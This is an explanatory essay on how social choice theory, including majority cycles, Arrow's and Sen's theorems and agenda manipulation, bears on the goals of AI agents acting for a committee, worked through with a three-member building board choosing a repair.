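# Social choice and the goals of AI agents that act for committees

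## How a committee's preferences become an agent's goal

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences, votes or judgments into one collective result. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use it to compare voting systems and to ask in what sense a whole society can prefer one policy to another. More recently, it has become relevant to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, such as ordering goods or booking a contractor. Some of these agents now work for several people at once, such as a project team, a family or the board of an apartment building. Those people may want different things, but the agent has one budget to spend and so needs one goal.

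The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow. In 1785, Condorcet showed that majority preferences can be inconsistent. In 1951, Arrow considered all possible voting methods rather than particular ones, and proved that none meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions when there are three or more options. Writers on AI took up the theory later, when they began to ask whose values a machine should act on.

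### One agent, several principals

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from law and economics. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes its legal definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard American reference work, under which an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Not everyone an agent talks to is a principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) covers agents that phone restaurants or negotiate for a single user, and these agents may have to protect the user's information from the person on the other end. When an agent acts for a building's board, a roofer who quotes it a price is also an outside party. The board members are all principals, so each has a claim on the agent's loyalty, and these claims can conflict.

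*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a single principal's preferences as a function u that assigns a number u(a) to each available action a, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. With several users there are several such functions, and an action that scores well on one may score badly on another. Yang and colleagues then have the agent maximise a weighted sum of the users' numbers, within limits set by an explicit policy, but the weights come from outside the model. In one of their tests, rank settles most of the conflicts. For example, a chief executive's order to halt a project overrides an engineer's request to continue it. *Harness-MU* (2026), another formal model of a multi-user agent, also places every user in a strict hierarchy of authority. In a committee of equals, no member's instruction overrides another's, so the agent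 has to get its goal from something other than rank.

Agents also run into options that the committee never discussed. For example, the board asks its agent to have the roof repaired, and the roofer offers half-price solar panels if the board signs this week. An agent with one principal can try to guess what she would want, though this may be hard because, as Kolt points out, even a single user's interests can be inconsistent or change over time. With a committee, there may be no fact about what it would want.

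Lawyers have argued over the same difficulty in legislatures. Manning (2015) describes the view, common among judges and scholars who stick closely to statutory text, that a multimember lawmaking body has no collective intent on any question hard enough to matter, partly because its decisions depend on the path taken to reach them. Kenneth Shepsle expressed this by calling Congress a "they", not an "it". Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that Congress lacks such intent but rejects the usual reason. He argues that a company can intend to settle a lawsuit when its general counsel intends to, even if others in the firm have never heard of the suit, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to the counsel. On this account, groups get intentions by delegating, and adding up the members' attitudes is neither necessary nor sufficient.

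Doerfler's point helps with half of the agent's problem. A board can resolve that whatever the agent decides about repairs counts as the board's decision, and the board then has an intention. But the resolution doesn't settle what the agent should decide. Ana, Ben and Chen will each judge the result by their own preferences, so the agent has to take those preferences into account somehow.

### The board example

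Ana, Ben and Chen are the board of a small building, and they instruct an AI agent that spends the repair budget. The money will pay for one job this year. Each of them rates the three candidates out of 10:

| | Roof | Heating | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Chen | 5 | 2 | 10 |

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the options. It has to be complete, so for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It also has to be transitive, so someone who prefers the roof to the heating and the heating to the lift also prefers the roof to the lift. Ana's ordering is roof, heating, lift. Ben's is heating, lift, roof, and Chen's is lift, roof, heating. The list of all three orderings is the preference profile.

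An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a preference profile into a collective ranking, choice or score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formally treats such a rule as a table that lists every possible profile and the group's result for each. Suppose three people vote yes or no on a single question, nobody abstains, and the result can be yes, no or a tie. The table has 8 rows and each row allows 3 results, so even this simple decision has 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. An instruction to "take everyone's views into account" rules out few of them. The table also holds only for a fixed set of people and options. A rule for roof, heating and lift has no row for solar panels, and the table doesn't show how to add one.

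The board could use majority rule, as most people would, and compare the jobs two at a time. Ana and Chen prefer the roof to the heating, so the roof wins by 2 to 1. Ana and Ben prefer the heating to the lift, so the heating wins by 2 to 1. But Ben and Chen prefer the lift to the roof, so the lift wins by 2 to 1, although transitivity would require the roof to rank above the lift.

This is a majority cycle, the pattern that Condorcet described. The majority has no orderly ranking of the jobs, even though each member does. If the agent's instruction is "do what the majority wants", no action carries it out. If the agent books the roofer, Ben and Chen would both rather have had the lift repaired. If it repairs the lift, Ana and Ben would rather have had the heating, and if it repairs the heating, Ana and Chen would rather have had the roof. Counting first, second and third places doesn't help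 either, because each job has exactly one of each. The agent therefore can't choose a job from the rankings alone without also favouring some member or some job.

The same problem appears with a choice function, a rule that specifies which options may be chosen from any available set. Any ranking gives a choice function that selects the highest-ranked option available. The board's majorities give only part of one. The agent chooses the roof over the heating, the heating over the lift, and the lift over the roof, but when all three are available the majorities select none, because each option loses to another. An agent that only ever chose between two options could follow the majority without detecting the problem.

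If three people each rank three options without ties, their rankings can combine in 216 ways, and 12 of those, about 1 in 18, produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this share grows with the number of voters and options when all combinations are equally likely, but that even small departures from that assumption can lower it considerably. Real committees do depart from it, because their members share information and often a sense of what the main issue is. The board example is therefore not typical, but an agent that makes many decisions for many groups will eventually encounter cycles, and it needs a goal that still works when it does.

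When majority preferences form a cycle, an agent can return the decision to the committee. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook on the design of computational agents, describes a purchasing agent that must choose a holiday for three friends whose preferences cycle in this way. It suggests that telling the friends their preferences cannot be reconciled may be better than producing a group preference with undesirable properties. This seems right for a holiday, but it is less satisfactory for a building that needs repairs in November, because nothing gets repaired while the board deliberates, and all three members could easily rank no repair last.

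### Four forms of a goal

What the committee has to settle depends on the kind of goal it wants to give.

The least demanding goal a committee can give an agent is a single instruction, such as "repair the roof". The members need to agree only on one option, or on a procedure for choosing one, and don't have to state any other preferences. But if no roofer is free until spring, the agent can't carry out the instruction and doesn't know the committee's second choice.

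A ranking such as "heating, then roof, then lift" deals with that, because the agent can work down the list until it finds a job that somebody can do. But the committee must first produce a complete and transitive ordering, and the board has just failed to get one from majority votes. A ranking also doesn't show how much the committee prefers one job to another, so the agent can't tell whether a heating repair that might fail is better than a roof repair that is certain to succeed.

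To choose between risky options, the agent needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred option is the one with the higher expected number, meaning the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. Suppose we consider only Ana, read her ratings as utilities, and count a failed repair as 0. A cheap roofer whose patch has a 50 per cent chance of holding is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her, which is less than the 6 of a certain heating repair. At 70 per cent the patch is worth 7 and she should take it. The break-even point is 60 per cent, which can't be worked out from a ranking. Every member therefore has to supply numbers that are meaningful under risk, and a 6 written on a form may not be. The committee then needs a way to combine the three members' functions into one.

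Korinek and Balwit point out in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) that a utility function always implies preferences, but that some preferences don't fit any utility function. Their example is lexicographic preferences. A board member has such preferences if she always chooses the safer of two plans and considers cost only when the plans are exactly equally safe. If safety and cost can both vary continuously, no single numerical scale can represent her preferences.

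The most ambitious form is a policy, which specifies in advance what the agent does in each situation it may face, including how it responds to new information. A small example is "Repair the heating, unless the roof leaks before December; ask us before signing for anything that is not on the list." *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) suggests that all of social choice theory may be viewed as an attempt to specify such a policy for a group. Of these forms, only a policy can deal with the solar panels, even if it just sends the agent back to the board. It is also the hardest form for the members to agree on, because they have to plan for events that haven't happened and may disagree about how likely those events are. Ana and Ben could rate every outcome identically and still want different policies if she expects the roof to fail this winter and he does not.

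### Decisions that come before the vote

Whatever form the goal takes, before views can be combined somebody has to choose whose views count, how the agent or its designers find out what those views are, and how they combine them into one. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum is writing about whole societies, and he argues against designers who hope to avoid ethical choices by letting a machine learn what people want. He replies that the machine can't settle these questions for itself, because the designer has to choose how it would settle them. He compares this to voting on who gets to vote. Women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them, because the existing process counted men's votes.

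Changing who has standing can change the result even if no board member changes their mind. In the board example, standing seems to belong only to the members, Ana, Ben and Chen. Suppose the agent also counts a tenant who ranks the jobs as Chen does. The lift now beats the roof by 3 to 1, the roof beats the heating by 3 to 1, and the heating and the lift tie at 2 to 2. The cycle is gone, and the lift no longer loses to either of the other jobs. In Baum's larger cases, the candidates for standing include children, future generations, animals and AI systems themselves. He adds that an AI system with standing could be copied until the copies outvoted everybody else.

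Baum doubts that each person has one consistent set of views, which makes measurement harder. He cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity, and much of the spread apparently came from differences in how the studies measured them. He also gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would speed if it learned her preferences from her driving, but save fuel if it learned them from a questionnaire.

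The form of the ballot can also change the result. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports a proposal to use approval voting, in which each voter accepts or rejects each option, for the highest-level decisions in AI design. If the board members approve the jobs they rated 6 or more, the heating gets two approvals and the other jobs get one each. If they approve the jobs they rated 5 or more, Chen also approves the roof, which then ties with the heating. The ratings are the same in both cases, and no one could say that 5 is the wrong cutoff.

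That leaves aggregation. Baum uses a cycle like the board's to show that combining rankings may produce no answer, and he considers counting how strongly people feel instead. Adding the board's ratings would put the heating first, one point ahead of the lift. But this only makes sense if a point from Ana stands for as much as a point from Ben, and neither their rankings nor their conduct at meetings establishes that. The ratings could also be combined in other ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even someone who accepts summed utilities as the ideal may often do better in practice with a different rule.

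An agent with no explicit rule for combining preferences still combines them in some way. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it and ended up repeating the obscenities of a persistent few. In effect, users could vote as often as they liked. Yang and colleagues suspect that language models without an explicit rule for conflicts may favour whoever words a request most assertively or turns up most often. If the board's agent works like that, and Ben sends it four messages about the heating while Ana and Chen are on holiday, it is using a rule that favours Ben and that the board would not have chosen.

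A housing board has an easier task than the designers Baum addresses, since its by-laws normally specify who the members are and how they vote. But those by-laws suit a show of hands at a meeting and are unlikely to cover an agent that infers what people want from a rating form or a string of messages. They may not cover members who reject trade-offs either. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may pollute beyond a certain limit and another who thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. An agent that tried to measure the strength of these views would find both infinite and opposed. The designer can cap both values so that the agent has a goal, but that goal rests on a false description of what both people believe.

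## Arrow's theorem as a limit on the agent's goal

Majority rule leaves Ana, Ben and Chen with a cycle, so they might look for a better rule, but Arrow's theorem limits what they can find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the theorem for any finite group of people and any fixed list of more than two options. Each person ranks the options, possibly with ties, and the aggregation rule gets no other information about what people want. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet five conditions at once.

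### The five conditions

For the board's agent, each condition is a requirement on the goal that the rule produces.

1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible preference profile. Someone who designs an agent before knowing which committee will use it needs a rule like this. If ties are possible, one person can rank three jobs in 13 ways, so a board of three can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.
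2. *Social ordering.* The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, so the agent can compare any two jobs and never goes round in a circle.
3. *Weak Pareto*, or the Pareto condition. If every member strictly prefers one job to another, the agent's goal ranks it higher.
4. *Nondictatorship.* There is no member whose strict preferences the goal follows on every profile, whatever the others want.
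5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The order of two jobs in the goal depends only on how the members rank those two.

Majority rule meets all of these conditions except social ordering, and obeying Ana meets all of them except nondictatorship. Nondictatorship is a weak condition. Mishra (2023) points out in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that a rule giving all the power to two people would satisfy it, though few would call that rule democratic.

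A points rule breaks independence. Suppose the agent gives each job 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a third. On the board's rankings every job gets 3 points, so the roof and the heating tie. If Chen then moves the roof above the lift and changes nothing else, the roof has 4 points and the heating still has 3. The roof is now ahead of the heating, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

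The condition also matters when a third option appears late. If the full list includes solar panels from the start, then under independence the agent can rank the roof against the heating without asking anybody about solar panels, and the roofer's offer can't reverse that ranking. Arrow defended the condition on similar grounds, arguing that nobody can observe people's preferences among unavailable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Gerry Mackie, who thinks this argument relies on two different senses of "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether they collectively preferred Gore to Bush, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Mackie's objection seems right for the board's three jobs, since the members have already rated the lift and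 the agent would be ignoring those ratings. Arrow's argument is stronger for options that nobody has thought of yet.

Critics have also attacked social ordering. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard of individual rationality to groups, which have no reason to meet it. Arrow later replied that transitivity makes a group's choice independent of the path it took, although path independence is a weaker requirement than transitivity. Buchanan's objection has less force here than it may have for a parliament, because the board wants an agent that can work down a ranking when its first choice falls through, which it can't do if the preferences are cyclic.

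### Why one member ends up deciding

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) looks for a pivotal member, who can move an option from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top by changing their own ballot, and then shows that this member is a dictator. For the board, the argument starts with a rule that meets every condition except, perhaps, nondictatorship. The same steps work for larger groups and longer lists of options.

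*Step 1.* If every member puts the heating either first or last, the agent's goal must also put it first or last, even if the members disagree about which. Suppose it didn't. Then some job, say the roof, would rank at least as high as the heating, and the heating would rank at least as high as another job, say the lift. Now let every member move the lift above the roof, unless it is there already, and leave the heating where it is. The rule still gives a result, by unrestricted domain. The heating is still at one end of every ballot, so no member's ranking of it against the roof or the lift has changed. The roof is therefore still at least as high as the heating, and the heating at least as high as the lift, by independence. It follows by transitivity that the roof is at least as high as the lift. But every member now prefers the lift to the roof, so the lift must be higher by the Pareto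 condition, which is a contradiction.

*Step 2.* At first, everyone puts the heating last, so by the Pareto condition the goal does too. Ana then moves the heating to the top of her ballot, followed by Ben and then Chen. Once all three have moved it, the goal must put it first, again by the Pareto condition. At every stage the heating is at one end of each ballot, so by step 1 it can never be in the middle of the goal. It therefore jumps from last to first when one member moves it. Suppose that member is Ben.

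*Step 3.* Ben is a dictator over the roof and the lift. Suppose he prefers the roof to the lift, while Ana and Chen rank those two in either order. Let Ben rank the heating between the roof and the lift, Ana rank it first and Chen rank it last.

| Ballots | Ana | Ben | Chen | Agent's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ben's move | heating first | heating last | heating last | heating last |
| After Ben's move | heating first | heating first | heating last | heating first |
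| New ballots | heating first | roof, heating, lift | heating last | roof, heating, lift |

On the new ballots, each member ranks the roof against the heating as they did before Ben's move, when the goal ranked the heating last, so by independence the goal ranks the roof above the heating. Each member ranks the heating against the lift as they did after Ben's move, when the goal ranked the heating first, so the goal also ranks the heating above the lift. By transitivity, the goal ranks the roof above the lift, even if Ana and Chen both prefer the lift. By independence, this result doesn't depend on where the members rank the heating, so the goal ranks the roof above the lift whenever Ben does. The same argument applies if Ben prefers the lift.

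*Step 4.* Ben is also a dictator over the pairs that include the heating. Repeating the argument with the lift in the heating's place shows that somebody is a dictator over the roof and the heating. That person must be Ben, because in step 2 he changed the order of those two jobs in the goal while Ana's and Chen's ballots stayed the same. Repeating the argument with the roof in the heating's place shows that he is also a dictator over the lift and the heating. The rule therefore breaks nondictatorship, so no rule meets all five conditions.

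Majority rule shows what goes wrong in step 3. Ben is pivotal under majority rule too, since he is the second of three to move. Suppose Ana's new ballot ranks the jobs heating, lift, roof, and Chen's ranks them lift, roof, heating. Majorities put the roof above the heating and the heating above the lift, but Ana and Chen outvote Ben and put the lift above the roof. This is the board's original cycle with Ana's and Ben's rankings swapped. A rule that judges each pair separately and must produce a transitive ranking has to overrule that last majority and put the roof above the lift, as Ben does.

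### Committees that escape the theorem

Arrow's theorem does not apply when a committee has only two options, because majority rule then meets all five conditions. The board could get down to two options by dropping a job before it votes. However, because the board's majorities form a cycle, whoever chooses which job to drop also determines which job wins.

Majority rule also works for longer lists if the members' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose the board has to choose whether to put 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000 pounds into reserve. Ana wants as little as possible and Ben as much as possible. Chen's order is 20,000, 30,000, 10,000, 40,000. In pairwise votes, 20,000 beats 10,000 with Ben's and Chen's support, and beats both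 larger sums with Ana's and Chen's. The results of the other votes are consistent with these, and the full ranking is 20,000, 30,000, 10,000, 40,000.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. The winner is the favourite of the median member, who is in the middle when members are ordered by the sum they want. Any smaller sum loses to that favourite because the median member and everyone who wants more vote against it, and any larger sum loses because the median member and everyone who wants less vote against it. In this example the collective ranking matches Chen's, but she isn't a dictator, because Ben would be the median member if she wanted 40,000 and he wanted 20,000.

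With an even number of members, ties can still spoil the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's remedy, which is to add the ballot of a "phantom" voter. This ballot must be single-peaked along the same line and fixed regardless of the members' preferences. A board of four could write such a ballot into its agent's instructions as a tie-breaker.

The board's preferences over the three repair jobs aren't single-peaked along any line. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves it to the reader to check this for a similar profile. If three options stand in a line, a member with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one last. But Ana ranks the lift last, Ben the roof and Chen the heating, so no job can go in the middle. The members might find a common line if they first agreed that urgency was what mattered.

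Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to use information on how strongly members prefer each option. Arrow excluded this information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Ranking options by the sum of members' ratings, as in the example that put the heating first, always gives a transitive order that respects unanimity. No member dictates the order, and whether the roof ranks above the heating doesn't depend on anyone's rating of the lift. But the result depends on how much each member's points count. If Ana's count double, the roof comes first with 26, ahead of the heating with 24 and the lift with 20. Ana's preferences can't show whether doubling is right, because doubling her ratings leaves all her choices the same, including those between risky options. The same question about weights arises for John Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums of utilities.

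### How often majorities cycle

Arrow proved that every rule fails on some profile, but his theorem doesn't show how often a real committee would produce one. Majority rule fails when the majority preferences form a cycle. If each member picks a ranking of three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent, with three members, 6.9 per cent with five and 8.8 per cent with a very large number. Extra options raise the chance more than extra members do. With three members, the chance that no option beats all the others is 11.1 per cent for four options and 16 per cent for five. An agent that put one three-way choice a month to a board of three who ranked the options at random would have about an even chance of encountering a cycle within a year.

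Shared information lowers these figures. Suppose each member has a 50 per cent chance of adopting the ranking in a surveyor's report, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance of a cycle for three members and three jobs then falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 36. If the chance of following the surveyor is 80 per cent, it falls to about 1 in 173. Political scientists have found cycles to be fairly rare in real elections. Some evidence suggests that discussion also helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Christian List and colleagues (2013), who found that deliberation sometimes moves a group's preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern.

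A committee can use majority rule whenever it gives a ranking and a second rule when there is a cycle. This combination still can't satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, but it will break independence only where a cycle is involved.

### What the theorem implies for AI

Mishra is much more pessimistic. He considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. He infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule allows developers to train a model this way while treating every rater equally. He also infers, from a later theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, that such a model can't respect the private preferences of all its users and therefore can't be aligned with everyone. He recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups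 of users.

Arrow's theorem doesn't support the point about equal treatment, since majority rule and giving points by rank both treat all members equally. Arrow showed that such rules break some other condition. To conclude that alignment fails, Mishra must also assume that an agent is aligned with a group only if its goal comes from a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions on every possible profile. He presents the conditions as ones that any reasonable rule should satisfy, but he doesn't defend independence, which many social choice theorists would give up. A failure on some profile also doesn't show that any actual group lacks an acceptable goal. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chen all ranked the roof first, their agent could repair it.

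Mishra's claim of impossibility rests on Sen's theorem. Sen proved that no rule can handle every combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and also give at least two people the final say over something private to each of them. Mishra's illustration doesn't produce this conflict. In it, two people rank three statements about a political party. One ranks "it's complicated" first, then "it's fascist", then "it isn't fascist". The other ranks "it isn't fascist" first, then "it's complicated", then "it's fascist". Mishra gives priority to "it's complicated" over "it's fascist", and to "it isn't fascist" over "it's complicated". These priorities yield a consistent ranking with "it isn't fascist" at the top, and they don't contradict anything the two people agree on.

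A conflict does arise if people care about each other's private affairs. Suppose the building has one free thermostat that turns the heating down at night. Ana most wants nobody to have it, but she would rather take it herself than listen to Ben complain about the cold. Ben thinks Ana wastes heat, so he most wants her to have it, then himself, then nobody. If each has the final say over their own flat, then nobody having it beats Ana having it, and Ben having it beats nobody having it. But both prefer Ana having it to Ben having it, which completes a cycle.

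To apply this to AI, Mishra has to assume that people's wishes about each other's private affairs count, and that they override individual rights when they are unanimous. One could reject either assumption and give Ben the thermostat. Mishra also has to assume that the system can't treat people differently. In one of his examples, a student doesn't want to see racist language from a classroom chatbot. The chatbot can avoid such language in her sessions without changing anyone else's, so her preference conflicts with other people's only if they have a say over what she reads.

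His recommendation of narrower systems needs another premise, because a small group, such as this three-member board, can have a cycle as easily as a large one. A group whose members think alike would help. *Aligned with Whom?* gives him some support, since Korinek and Balwit expect smaller communities to agree on more than larger ones do. But the board has one building and one repair budget, so giving each member a separate agent wouldn't settle how to spend the money.

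Korinek and Balwit accept that Arrow's theorem generally rules out a complete social ranking, but they think partial alignment is still possible. If everyone prefers A to B and A to C but people disagree about B and C, the group has a partial ordering. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices don't contradict that ordering. A group without a full ranking can therefore still give its agent some guidance. This doesn't help the board much, because its three members don't all agree on the order of any two jobs. If they all prefer any repair to none, the agent knows that it must repair something, but it would count as aligned whichever job it chose.

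Korinek and Balwit suggest extending the ordering by accepting near-universal agreement in place of unanimity. How low the threshold can be without allowing cycles depends on the number of options. In a cycle of three options, every member disagrees with at least one of the three comparisons, so the comparisons can't all have more than two-thirds support. A threshold above two-thirds therefore rules out cycles among three options, and ten options need a threshold above 90 per cent. Each majority on the board has exactly two-thirds support, so a threshold low enough to include those majorities would bring the cycle back.

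In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue instead that a group that ranks its options and wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes has to weaken independence. Many rules are then available, and which properties matter depends on the application. For example, a rule for an online vote should give people no reason to vote under several names, but this doesn't matter for a show of hands in a meeting. They also warn that building separate systems for separate groups may divide people unnecessarily and bring the systems into conflict.

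The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count, the points rule used earlier, puts C first with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's over B, and puts B first.

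*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a single system involves many kinds of collective decision. Developers must decide whether to build it, how to combine conflicting labels in its training data, and which objectives to train it on. A rule that suits one of these decisions may not suit the others.

Developers have often made the choice without saying so. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, the standard way of learning a score from people's comparisons ranks a model's answers by the Borda count. Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, and the score then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Neither rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but systems trained on such scores are widely used,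 so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from giving a machine a goal.

Choosing a rule to suit each use therefore seems the most workable of these positions, but it requires a safeguard. Arrow's framework assumes that the rule is fixed before anyone knows the rankings. Once the 23 ballots are known, anyone who may choose among these three rules can also choose the winner. The board would have to adopt its rule before the members submit their rankings, and the agent shouldn't be free to change it afterwards.

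## How the order of votes decides what the agent is told to do

Ana, Ben and Chen will probably vote on one question at a time until one job is left, and then tell the agent to do that job, rather than write out complete rankings and apply a rule to them. The agenda is the order in which the options or questions come up. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the agenda can determine which job the agent is told to do, even though the majority wins every vote and no member's preferences change.

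### Two ways of voting in sequence

Most of the theory concerns two procedures that parliaments use. In the amendment procedure, the committee votes between the first two options on the agenda, then between the winner and the third option, and so on down the list. The option that wins the last vote becomes the committee's decision. In the successive procedure, the committee votes on one option at a time and stops at the first one that a majority accepts. If it rejects every option but the last, the last wins by default.

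Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, list Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the US Congress as users of the amendment procedure, and France, Germany, Norway and Spain as users of the successive procedure. Actual agendas often don't follow either procedure exactly. Horan (2021), in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, describes how Congress handles a bill with two conflicting amendments. Members vote on the first amendment and, if it fails, on the second, as in the successive procedure. They then choose between the resulting bill and the existing law, as in the amendment procedure.

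Suppose the board uses the amendment procedure and everyone votes sincerely, meaning that in each vote a member supports whichever of the two jobs she prefers, without thinking about later votes. Three jobs allow three agendas, because the order of the first two doesn't matter.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Agent's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof against heating | Roof | Roof against lift | Repair the lift |
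| Heating against lift | Heating | Heating against roof | Repair the roof |
| Lift against roof | Lift | Lift against heating | Repair the heating |

In a cycle of three jobs, each job beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the job that enters the voting last always wins. The winner of the first vote has already beaten the only job it can beat, so it loses the second vote. A member who wants the lift repaired only has to make the harmless-sounding suggestion that the board "first choose between the roof and the heating".

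Under the successive procedure, a member who votes sincerely accepts a job only if she prefers it to every job still to come. Each job is the favourite of one member, so the board always rejects the first job by 2 to 1 and then chooses between the other two by majority vote. With the agenda roof, heating, lift, the successive procedure selects the heating, while the amendment procedure selects the lift from the same preferences.

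Under the amendment procedure, the order of votes can change the result only when no option beats each of the others one-on-one. An option that does is called a Condorcet winner, and it wins every vote it takes part in, wherever it enters. The successive procedure can reject a Condorcet winner. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, gives an example in which three voters rank four options as A, B, C, D; D, A, B, C; and B, C, A, D. Option A beats each of the others by 2 to 1. But if A comes up first, only one voter prefers it to all three of the others, so the group rejects it, and B wins in the next round.

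For a board of three choosing among three jobs, the agenda can change the result under the amendment procedure only in the 12 combinations of rankings that form a cycle. Under the successive procedure, it can change the result in all 48 combinations where the three members have different favourites. This fits a general result that Yang attributes to Duncan Black and Nicholas Miller: if some agenda makes an option win under the amendment procedure, some agenda also makes it win under the successive procedure.

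### A worse option for everyone

Suppose the roofer's offer of solar panels now joins the list, and the members rank the four jobs as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Roof | Heating | Solar | Lift |
| Ben | Heating | Solar | Lift | Roof |
| Chen | Lift | Roof | Heating | Solar |

The board uses the amendment procedure and first votes between the heating and the roof. The roof wins with Ana's and Chen's votes but then loses to the lift, which Ben and Chen prefer. The lift loses to the solar panels, which Ana and Ben prefer, so the board instructs the agent to buy solar panels.

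But Ana, Ben and Chen all prefer the heating to the solar panels. The procedure has violated the Pareto condition, although each separate vote satisfies it. The board never compared the two jobs, because the heating was eliminated in the first round. An agent that received only the final instruction couldn't detect this. If it also had the members' rankings, it could at least tell them that they all preferred the heating.

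This result is unlikely if nobody plans the agenda. Four options allow 12 agendas under the amendment procedure, and the solar panels win under only one. The roof wins under five, and the heating and the lift win under three each. But someone who knew the rankings and wanted to sell solar panels could find the right agenda in a few minutes.

A person can also control the result by adding an option. Without the solar panels, the lift would have won the same series of votes. Yang also considers removing options and persuading some members to abstain or others to turn up.

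### Which options an agenda can reach

Under sincere voting, the options that some agenda can make the winner are those in the top cycle, the smallest set of options in which every member beats every option outside it by a majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option. On the board's original list, it contains all three jobs. With the solar panels added, it contains all four, because solar beats lift, lift beats roof, roof beats heating, and heating beats solar.

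Bredereck and colleagues report Miller's result that, under the amendment procedure with sincere voters, an option can win under some agenda if and only if it belongs to the top cycle. An option outside the top cycle cannot win, because once an option from the top cycle has entered, only another option from the top cycle can defeat it. To make a particular option in the top cycle win, one finds a chain of majority victories that starts with that option and runs through the rest of the top cycle, then enters the options in reverse order. The chain from solar to lift to roof to heating gives the agenda under which the solar panels won. Any options outside the top cycle can be entered first, since every option in the top cycle defeats them.

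Members who know the agenda and each other's preferences may not vote sincerely. Suppose the board votes on the roof against the heating, and then on the winner against the lift. Ana likes the roof best and the lift least. She can see that the roof would lose to the lift but the heating would beat it, so she votes with Ben for the heating, and the heating wins. Choosing how to vote by looking ahead to where each result would lead is called strategic or sophisticated voting.

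The agenda still affects which job wins when board members vote strategically. If they vote first between the heating and the lift, then between the winner and the roof, the lift wins. If they vote first between the lift and the roof, then between the winner and the heating, the roof wins. Each job can still win under some agenda, but the job added last no longer wins as it does under sincere voting. Someone who wants a particular job done therefore has to know whether the others will vote sincerely before choosing an agenda.

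With four options, strategic voting gives some protection. On the agenda that led to the solar panels, Chen would realise in the second vote that the lift would later lose to the solar panels, and would vote for the roof instead. The roof would then win both that vote and the last one. The solar panels would not win on any other agenda under the amendment procedure either. Miller showed that strategic voters never end up with a "covered" option. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The heating covers the solar panels because it beats both them and the lift, the only option they can beat. An option is always covered if everybody prefers some other option to it.

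Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found exactly which options can win under strategic voting. An option can win if it heads a chain in which each option beats all those below it, and no option outside the chain beats everything in it. The roof heads such a chain, with the heating and solar below it. The lift is the only other job, and it beats the roof but not the heating or solar. The heating and the lift can also head chains of their own. This condition is stricter than Miller's, which requires only that an option be uncovered. In Banks's example with nine options, six meet Miller's condition but only five can win.

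Banks also proved that when there is no Condorcet winner, at least three options can win under strategic voting. In such cases, strategic voting narrows the agenda setter's choice of outcomes but doesn't eliminate it.

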